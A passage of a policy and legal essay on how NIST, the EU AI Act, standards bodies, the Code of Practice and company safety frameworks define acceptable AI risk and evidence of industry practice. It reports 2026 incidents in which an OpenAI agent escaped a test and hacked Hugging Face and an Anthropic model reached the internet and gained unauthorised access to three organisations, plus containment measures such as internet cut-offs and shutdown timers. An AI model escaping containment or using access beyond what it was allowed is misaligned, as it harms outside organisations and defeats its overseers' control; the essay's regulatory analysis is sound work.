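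COBOL is the clearest evidence that slow standards can hold back fast technology. But a specific standard can last even when the technology changes quickly. The Data Encryption Standard lasted for 21 years, while computers changed enormously, because its subject was narrow and users' need for it stayed the same. Some needs in AI are similarly stable. Safe doses of common drugs change much less often than chatbots do, so a dosing test could remain useful through many generations of models if somebody kept writing new questions.

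Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow tools. They would expect a car's AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes. They are more doubtful about such tests for general-purpose models, whose uses are too many and varied for one set of tests to cover.

NIST could also publish faster through informal publications, and it issued 144 of them on computing between 1977 and 1986, alongside its formal standards. The slow pace of formal standards is therefore a better reason to leave specific advice out of them than to give none at all.

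### Agencies holding back

An agency that could write a specific rule may decide not to, because the rule might freeze a technology that is still improving. Coglianese and Lazer point out that if a regulation requires one method, firms have no incentive to look for a cheaper one. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

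Choi concludes that the wish to protect innovation cannot fully explain why NIST's frameworks name no specific practices, because NIST has not become stricter as each technology matured. NIST has studied software standards for more than 50 years, yet its Cybersecurity Framework still lacks objective metrics. It has also worked on AI for more than 30 years, including research since 1994 on neural networks that read handwriting. Choi's argument is convincing for ordinary software but weaker for chatbots, because experience in testing how well computers read handwritten forms is little help in deciding how a general-purpose model should answer medical questions.

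Choi also suggests a more practical motive. Recent presidents have asked NIST to quickly improve cybersecurity and AI as a whole, and a framework without firm requirements is a way to show progress. NIST released the Cybersecurity Framework within a year of the president's order and worked on the AI framework for 18 months, whereas a single processing standard used to take three to five years. NIST could also avoid the questions it had failed to settle in the 1980s by collecting the available approaches without choosing between them.

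### Pressure from industry

Loose frameworks are easy for companies to follow, so companies may be the reason the frameworks are loose. Some legal scholars suspect that software companies exaggerate the technical obstacles to delay regulation. Julie Cohen, whom Choi cites, describes the way industries write standards as slow, secretive and resistant to public oversight. Strong evidence for this explanation would be a case in which experts agreed on a firm requirement and companies had it removed.

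Choi mentions that software vendors successfully pushed for a looser standard for aircraft software, and that Microsoft more recently led the effort behind NIST's framework for secure software to head off more rigid alternatives. He does not say, however, that experts had agreed on the stricter requirements in either case.

He still doubts that industry pressure explains the substance of NIST's documents. The laws of 1988 and 1995 require NIST to work with private organisations, but not to give in to them. Under White House policy, an agency may use its own standard if no consensus standard exists or the existing one is impractical, as long as it documents the need. The timing also supports his view, since NIST published its open-ended guideline on testing in 1983, five years before Congress changed its mission, when it was one of the most influential members of the private standards groups.

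The timing makes it unlikely that those two laws caused the vagueness, but companies could have been pressing for loose terms before 1988. The Microsoft case suggests that companies at least help to keep such terms in place. A reader could gauge the pressure over a particular clause by comparing its drafts with the companies' comments on them. If a number disappears after companies object to it, the reader could check whether they gave evidence that it was wrong or only complained about the cost.

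### Whether another agency could do better

Choi doubts that any central agency would succeed where NIST failed. An agency usually has an advantage over a court because it can gather experts, turn their knowledge into uniform rules and enforce those rules nationwide. It loses much of that advantage when the experts have no settled view. He discusses three agencies with more power than NIST, and all of them have struggled with software.

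- The Department of Defense required its projects to use Ada, a programming language it had developed to improve the quality of code. Many projects ignored the rule or manipulated the system of exemptions, and the department abandoned it in 1997.
- The Food and Drug Administration reviews software in medical devices before companies can sell it. It drafted a general software policy in 1987, never completed it and withdrew it in 2005. For devices that use AI, it has moved towards letting manufacturers plan their own future changes.
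- The Federal Trade Commission brings cases against individual companies for unreasonable security. Critics object that it does not tell companies in advance what it considers reasonable.

All three were trying to cover a very wide range of software, so their difficulties are weaker evidence against narrow standards. Choi himself regards NIST's tests of COBOL compilers and encryption products as highly successful. He gave reasons for optimism about AI in his 2024 essay, and he adds that AI's core methods, like those of encryption, are mathematical, which makes objective measurement easier. For example, NIST could certify standard data sets for testing.

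The comparison with encryption is limited because the strength of an encryption algorithm depends largely on the algorithm itself, while the harm from a chatbot's answer also depends on who reads it and what they do next. Standard data sets could test whether a model gives the right dose, but they would be less useful for predicting whether a frightened parent will report a child's weight correctly or follow the advice.

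Other writers think regulators can already set some specific rules. Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky, whom Choi cites, propose a defined list of worst practices that would make software developers automatically liable. Experts may find it easier to agree on such a list than on the best way to build a system. Some narrow practices of this sort appeared for AI in 2026. Coglianese and Crum would allow narrow rules where good practice is obvious, but only alongside a general duty to manage risk, because no list can cover harms nobody has thought of yet.

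Coglianese and Crum illustrate the value of that wider duty with a 2018 accident in Arizona, when a self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her correctly. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have recommended more tests in the dark. The reviewer would not have needed a regulation about night driving to recommend this, but would still have had to decide how many night-time tests were enough. Knowing how many other companies were running would have helped. Choi wants NIST to collect and publish such information about the few companies that lead AI development, so that any future standard starts from what they do.

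## How EU law passes the question to standards bodies and a code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes risk management compulsory for many AI developers. It covers high-risk systems, such as software for hiring staff, and general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or model and markets it under its own name. But the Act contains very few numbers, and the EU has left the details on high-risk systems to standards bodies and many of those on general-purpose models to a code of practice.

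### Acceptable risk under Article 9

The provider of a high-risk system must identify and estimate the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures against them. Under paragraph 5 of the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, those measures must be good enough that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable", but the sentence doesn't specify who judges it.

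The provider is the first to decide what risk is acceptable. Suppose the medicines chatbot is a high-risk system, as it might be if it legally counted as a medical device. The company would have to estimate how often the chatbot gets doses wrong, reduce the errors as far as technically feasible, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Paragraph 8 also requires the company to test the chatbot before release against thresholds that it has set in advance and that are "appropriate to the intended purpose". The pass mark of 97 per cent is one such threshold. An inspector could ask the company to defend that figure, but Article 9 gives no other figure to compare it with.

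Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, check their own compliance, while an outside body has to approve many medical devices. After release, national authorities can order corrections or take a system off the market, even one that complies with the Act if it still endangers people. But the provider can't find out before release which threshold an authority would accept.

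*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the EU was negotiating the law, called the Commission's original test of acceptability unworkable. It supported European Parliament amendments that would have introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs against benefits, and it wanted more guidance from regulators. The final text adopts only part of this. Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, but paragraph 5 mentions neither reasonableness nor cost. If a pharmacist's checks would halve the chatbot's errors but double its price, it isn't clear whether the company may skip them.

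### The presumption of conformity

A provider can get more certainty from a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Under Article 40 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*), a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to conform to the Act once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal. An authority that disagrees must then show why. The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the Act's requirements, so a standard on record-keeping doesn't help a provider show that its system's risks are acceptable. Providers don't have to use the standards, but those that don't must demonstrate compliance in another way.

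Since 1985, EU legislators have written the essential requirements for products and left the technical details to standards bodies. For toys, those details include the dimensions of a cylinder that testers use to identify parts small enough to choke a child. This arrangement gives manufacturers a definite limit if someone eventually sets those details.

### Late standards and later deadlines

For AI, that job belongs to Joint Technical Committee 21, which two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. According to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, the committee has 18 published documents and 35 under development. The first number overstates its progress, because it includes technical reports on subjects such as environmental sustainability and one standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

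EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard written to support the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, so following it creates no presumption that the remaining risk in a product is acceptable.

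The risk management standard is still a draft, which CEN and CENELEC sent to their national members for comment in May 2026. Another draft, on logging, transparency and human oversight, reached the same stage on 28 May, more than 15 months after its due date. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives its publication date as 30 May 2027. This delay could also affect the risk management standard, because its draft incorporates parts of the logging, transparency and oversight draft.

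To save time, the committee's parent organisations can use an exceptional procedure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the national members respond positively to a draft standard, the organisations can publish it without the usual final vote and leave any comments for the next version.

The EU has also moved the deadlines. It originally gave providers two or three years to prepare. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission then proposed a preparation period that would start only when standards or other guidance were ready, with final dates in case they never were. Legislators kept the final dates and dropped the link to the standards.

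| Version | Stand-alone high-risk systems | High-risk systems built into regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act (2024) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after standards or guidance are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after standards or guidance are ready; 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Final amendment (2026) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

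The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first of the old deadlines. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the extra time should allow the standards bodies to finish, but it may not be enough. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. If the logging standard comes out on 30 May 2027 and takes as long, providers of hiring tools will have about three months to apply it before their duties begin. Those duties will begin on schedule even if the standard is not ready.

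*Article 41* lets the European Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late, fail to comply with its request or do too little for fundamental rights, and if it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable period. Following these specifications gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. Departing from them is harder than departing from a standard, because the provider has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

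### What the draft on risk management contains

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a management standard meant to turn Article 9 into engineering practice. Under its scope clause, providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Of the five questions used earlier for NIST's framework, it clearly answers who must act and what they must do, but it leaves the provider to set the acceptable level of risk.

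The sentence closely follows one in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, from which the draft also takes a definition. Medical devices, however, have many other standards that set actual limits, for example on how much electric current may leak into a patient. The AI draft likewise allows other standards or regulations to require specific methods for a particular system. Few such standards exist for AI so far, so a provider that follows the requirements from Article 9 through to the draft is, for now, instructed to choose its own number.

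The draft could still make a weak pass mark harder to defend. The criteria have to be objective, and an annex deals with the evidence for them. The provider must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the draft defines as currently and generally accepted good practice in technology. This does not necessarily include the latest experimental research. If most dosing chatbots scored 97 per cent on a respected test, a company that set its pass mark at 90 would have to explain why. But AI often has no agreed test, and without one an auditor has no generally accepted practice to judge the company's pass mark against.

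### The Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The Act does not define an acceptable level of systemic risk.

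Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, each signatory writes its own risk acceptance criteria into its company safety framework. The chapter does constrain them:

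- For the main risks, which include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, the criteria must take the form of measurable tiers, defined at least partly by what the model can do.
- At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.
- The signatory must justify its claim that the tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it must add a safety margin for errors and uncertainty.
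- If it finds the risk unacceptable, it can't simply go ahead with developing or releasing the model.

These terms are firmer than NIST's advice to have a plan for halting, because signatories commit to acting on the result. But they don't specify where the critical tier should begin. Suppose two companies test whether their models help beginners plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. One sets its critical tier where beginners succeed twice as often with the model as without it, and the other where they succeed five times as often. Both tiers are measurable, but if each model triples the success rate, only the first company has to treat its model as critical.

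The Code limits this freedom mainly through the phrase "state of the art", which it applies to the frameworks and to model evaluations. Its glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. That is a much higher bar than in the draft standard, where the phrase means generally accepted good practice. It is also higher than the bar for ordinary negligence, as Choi describes it. A lawyer who finds the phrase in a European document should therefore check which definition applies. The Code's definition is hard to apply, because researchers at the forefront often disagree and the forefront moves every few months.

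### What the AI Office can do about weak criteria

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models and has had formal enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. If it thought the second company's tier was too high, it would probably talk to the company first. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns.

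Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three levels of formal action, starting with a request for documents and information. The AI Office can next get access to the model and evaluate it with help from outside experts. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

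The office would therefore not have to accept the fivefold tier just because the company had written it down. But it would have to explain what was wrong with the tier without a number from the Act or the Code to rely on. To impose a fine, the Commission must also find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. To find negligence, it would have to decide what a careful provider would have done, much as an American court would. According to The Next Web, the unit in charge had only 36 people when the powers took effect.

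### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first dispute over adequate precautions will probably be about containment, which means keeping a model inside its test environment. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three other organisations.

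The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July. In August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws partly on reporting by Euronews. The office's questions to providers cover external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

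Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The case may depend on whether the Act applies at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's preamble gives that view some support, since it says providers should manage systemic risk over a model's whole life cycle. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and real companies were hacked. But the Act defines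 such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which fits an unintended escape poorly.

If the Commission decides that the exemption doesn't apply and finds a breach, it will have to explain which precautions were missing. These might include cutting off internet access, having someone watch the agent during the test, or something stricter. Other developers could then compare their own precautions with a specific decision, which neither the Act nor the Code gives them now. A settlement might be less useful, because if OpenAI or Anthropic promised better containment and the Commission closed the case, nobody would learn whether the original precautions had been adequate.

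### Value judgements by private bodies

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is partly a value judgment. For a hiring tool, somebody has to decide how often it may wrongly reject qualified people, and whether it may do so more often for one group than another. Engineers can measure these rates, but their training doesn't qualify them to say which rates are fair.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about leaving such matters to CEN and CENELEC. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards, and that the public should know who the experts work for because the standards have legal effects. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it had no documents showing them.

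In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission pointed to its controls before, during and after the drafting. It writes the request that the standards must fulfil. Seven of its officials observe the committee without a vote. It reviews each finished standard and can refuse to cite it. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after citation. Consumers also have some representation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

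These controls make it unlikely that a standard will openly contradict the Act. They are weaker on questions of value, because the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard fits the law, and a law that requires only "acceptable" risk is compatible with many different levels of risk. Under the faster procedure, a consumer group's objection to a draft may also have to wait for the next version. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

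Making the committee more open would not fully answer the objection, because the draft on risk management leaves the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable. The company selling the hiring tool will make that value judgement, and it has a financial interest in the answer. Common specifications would be one way to return the decision to a public body. The Commission would have to consult an advisory forum and submit its text to a committee of member states, and it could set a maximum error rate specifically for hiring tools.

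## How to establish what developers actually do

Even when a developer sets its own limit, others can compare that limit with its competitors'. The draft European standard on risk management calls for providers to take account of generally accepted good practice, and American courts treat industry custom as relevant but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. Someone therefore has to find out what developers actually do, but most of the public evidence covers only what they have promised.

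The question of what developers usually do is too broad to investigate unless it is narrowed to one precaution, one group of companies and one date. In the case of the medicines chatbot, the user's lawyer might ask how many companies selling chatbots for medical questions had a pharmacist check answers about dangerous drugs in the month of the release. The choice of group can decide the result, because including every company that trains a language model would probably make the pharmacist look like a rare extra. The date matters because practice can change within weeks. It is best to settle all three before looking at the evidence, or each side will pick the group and month that suit it.

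### Sources of evidence and their weaknesses

- **Company safety frameworks** are developers' own published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. They are easy to obtain and to date, but they contain promises. They also deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they are little help on wrong doses. A company may have more than one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU, and kept its older Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the older document may define catastrophic risk differently, so a lawyer who quotes one should check the other.
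- **Model reports**, also called model cards or system cards, usually accompany a new model and describe its training, limitations and test results. They are closer to conduct because they cover tests the company has run. The company still decides which results to include.
- **Incident disclosures** describe real events, often in useful detail. But a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a clean record may only mean that nobody looked.
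- **Outside assessments** put several companies on one scale. Most assessors work from public documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, acknowledges that its staff cannot verify individual claims and find it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice.
- **Expert surveys** collect opinions about what companies should do. They are evidence of best practice rather than custom.

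Courts, regulators and some auditors can also demand internal records, which are usually better evidence than public material. The public material helps them decide which records to ask for.

### What experts agreed on in 2023

Experts had endorsed a long list of precautions before most developers published a framework. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). The survey contained 50 statements, each naming something that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) should do. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded.

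On average, 85 per cent of respondents agreed with each statement. Agreement reached 98 per cent for seven of them, including risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, red-teaming and third-party model audits. A majority agreed with every statement but one.

The statements were short and general, however. The one on red-teaming was that companies should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models, but it didn't specify how many people should do the testing, for how many days, or what result should delay the release. Schuett and colleagues suspect that agreement would have been lower if they had specified how to carry out each practice. The statements also gave no date, so some respondents may have meant "now" and others "when general intelligence is close".

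The statement on pausing has the same gap. Respondents strongly supported halting development once a company detects "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", rating the statement 1.6 on average on a scale from −2 to 2. But they could agree with it whether they would stop as soon as a model gave beginners a little help with a weapon or only when it could replace an expert. One question the researchers listed as still open is what a company should do after finding such capabilities.

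About half the respondents worked at AI companies, and on average they agreed with the items on the list more strongly than the academics did. This makes it harder for a developer to dismiss the list as the wishes of outsiders, although the respondents gave their own views, not their employers', and the researchers chose whom to invite.

The survey also shows how far best practice can be from custom. Respondents supported having a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team, but Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that the companies had any of these. Participants at a workshop held during the survey said good practice spreads slowly partly because a company's records of the risks it has found could become evidence against it in a lawsuit. If companies publish less for that reason, the public record will contain the least information about the risks that matter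 most in court.

### The evaluation of twelve company frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which made a more detailed check possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the twelve published by then. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management.

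They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four categories of equal weight:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds and describes possible harms, including ones nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it accepts and which measurements would show that a model has gone too far.
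- Risk treatment covers safeguards and whether they keep working.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks.

For each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A zero meant the company had not mentioned the subject, 50 meant a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 meant the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores for consistency. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can look up the passage behind any score they disagree with.

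Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI second with 33, and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also built a hypothetical framework from the best provision any company had on each criterion, and it scored 54 per cent. They call this score the peer ceiling.

| Category | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
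| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The median of 18 per cent measures developers against a deliberately ambitious benchmark, based on industries that have managed serious hazards for decades, so it does not mean that the typical developer is 82 per cent short of reasonable care. But the median leaves out six companies that had made the same promise and published nothing. Counting each of them as zero would lower it to 13.5 per cent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

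Scores on individual criteria are more useful evidence of custom than the totals. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that a written procedure for this decision is customary among developers that publish frameworks. The same argument would fail for internal audit, where seven companies scored zero, or for an executive in charge of risk, where eight did. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

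The scores for risk analysis are low largely because the frameworks lack numbers. In many frameworks, the company promises to act if a model gives an attacker "meaningful uplift" but never defines "meaningful". A measurable limit might require that attempts to bypass safeguards succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting such limits.

### What the ceiling says about feasibility

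A company may argue that a precaution is unrealistic for an AI developer. The peer ceiling partly answers this argument, because at least one competitor has committed to each provision in it. G42 scored 90 per cent for a management committee on AI risk, OpenAI scored 90 per cent for a standing group that advises its leaders, and Anthropic scored 75 per cent for an executive who oversees its framework. A developer with none of these would have to explain why it could not do what its competitors have committed to do.

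The argument is strongest for governance. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and AI companies can borrow these practices. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the wide gap in governance is a problem of adoption, whereas the low ceiling for risk analysis may mean that good methods don't yet exist. If so, a company could plausibly defend not quantifying its risk tolerance by saying that nobody knows how, but that would be a poor defence for having no risk officer.

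But the ceiling combines promises from different companies, and some of them may have been easy to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers count as leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with less capable models can promise drastic action at a danger level that it does not expect to reach. No company has adopted all the provisions together, so their combined burden is unknown. The ceiling is also likely to be slightly too high, because choosing the best of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select scores in which the assessors were too generous.

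### From documents to conduct

A company will get a low score if it publishes little, even if it guards its models well, and a company that publishes good promises will get a high score even if it ignores them. As an example of a broken promise, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria also reward the presence of a provision more than its quality, so a company could score well for having a precise danger threshold even if it was set far too high to catch anything.

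Rankings depend on what the assessor counts. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, also considered evidence outside the frameworks, such as safety research and model cards, and gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20.

The Future of Life Institute's index is newer and broader. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel looked at policies and some results, such as safety benchmark scores and the handling of serious incidents. The grades cannot be converted into SaferAI's percentages, because panel members could weight the evidence as they saw fit, but they suggest that the main weaknesses of 2025 persisted. Several companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines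 approached, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and anyone judging a particular company should use those instead of the 2025 scores.

Companies sometimes act on their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers applied stricter safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a danger threshold. They also cite a study which found that companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments much better than others. Outsiders have few ways to check whether companies follow their frameworks, because there are no standardised external audits.

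Even full compliance would not show that the practices work. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence of real-world effectiveness as limited, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to compare companies that use a practice with companies that don't. They add that there is no established method for validating, before a release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A developer that shows it did what its competitors do would therefore need separate evidence to show that this made its users safer.

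### Pauses, internet access and release reviews in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind showed in 2026 how far developers' actions can diverge from their promises. Many frameworks provide for a pause if a model becomes too dangerous. By July, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one, but the proposals depended on well-resourced developers in several countries stopping together, on terms that each could verify.

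OpenAI then stopped some of its work without waiting for the others. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: its agent's attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in the Preparedness Framework. The company stopped work again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access.

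Anyone who wants to cite the August pause as evidence of custom has to find out what OpenAI actually stopped. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a pause in "frontier training efforts". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described a narrower pause, in the largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's training logs would show which runs it halted and for how long. The same records from the autumn would be needed for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The positions they took before July are not enough, since OpenAI's own position would have been a poor guide to its conduct.

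Limits on internet access are easier to describe exactly. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached outside systems during tests, so neither company's containment was sufficient. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out its new safeguards, under which frontier training now runs without live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and a separate mechanism can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

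These rules are much more specific than most of what the frameworks contain. The ban on live access is prescriptive, the 35-second requirement is a performance standard, and an inspector could test both. The rules are good evidence that a frontier developer can work this way, but the practice would be customary only if other developers had similar rules on the same date.

OpenAI has also recommended more than it does itself. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, so for now they count as best practice.

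All three companies provide for some review before release, but they differ in who can stop a model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The company's leaders can decide without the group, but a board committee can review their decisions and the board can reverse them. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI assessed, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, while the board and a separate trust receive the underlying reports. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils, but a later version refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

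Companies also differ in when they conduct the review. A model can cause harm before its release if thousands of employees are already using it, and the July index recommended that OpenAI assess that risk before wide internal use. By November, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before its release, so a lawyer could no longer rely on the July criticism to describe its practice.

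### Clauses tied to competitors

Some frameworks let a company relax its precautions when a competitor has weaker ones. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would add little to the risk. OpenAI's framework has a comparable clause. Google DeepMind added one in the third version of its framework, which lets the company consider how much a model increases the risk already posed by competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so Meta's model might not meet it if a rival's model has the same capability.

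The case for these clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can use another model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, notes that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

Suppose companies A, B and C each refuse to release a model until it blocks 99 per cent of the dangerous requests in a shared test. Company C runs short of money and releases a model that blocks 95 per cent. Company B, whose framework has a clause like Anthropic's, lowers its own limit to 95 per cent, and Company A follows. Each model now answers 50 dangerous requests in every 1,000 instead of 10. A and B have both kept to their frameworks, but a survey of the industry a year later would find that the custom has fallen to 95 per cent.

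The change is also hard to reverse. If C went back to 99 per cent, attackers could still use A and B, so C's effort would seem to achieve little. A and B face the same problem, so all three might prefer the old limit and still have no reason to be the first to return to it.

The strength of the excuse depends on the hazard. It has some force when a model might reveal dangerous information, because an attacker needs only one source. It has hardly any force for containment failures. If one company's agent breaks out of a test and attacks a hospital, the damage is just as great even if another company's agent attacked a bank the week before. A clause that covers every kind of risk is therefore much harder to defend than one limited to information that is already easy to get.

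Anyone measuring custom should keep the old versions of each framework and look for the reason behind every change. If companies attribute a fall from 99 to 95 per cent to competition, the fall is not evidence that experts came to consider 95 per cent sufficient. Companies often give no explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several commitments between February and August 2025 without a clear justification. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published extensive reasons for removing its promise to pause unilaterally, so outsiders can dispute its reasoning.

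A common minimum would weaken the excuse, because no company would have to fear that its rivals were doing less. OpenAI has promised to work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. In September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a safety pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult. Participants in the 2023 workshop had already pointed out that such cooperation could raise antitrust concerns. The companies would also have to agree on what would trigger a joint pause, what would end it, and who would decide, which their proposals had not specified as of July 2026.

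## How a court judges reasonable care when practice is unsettled

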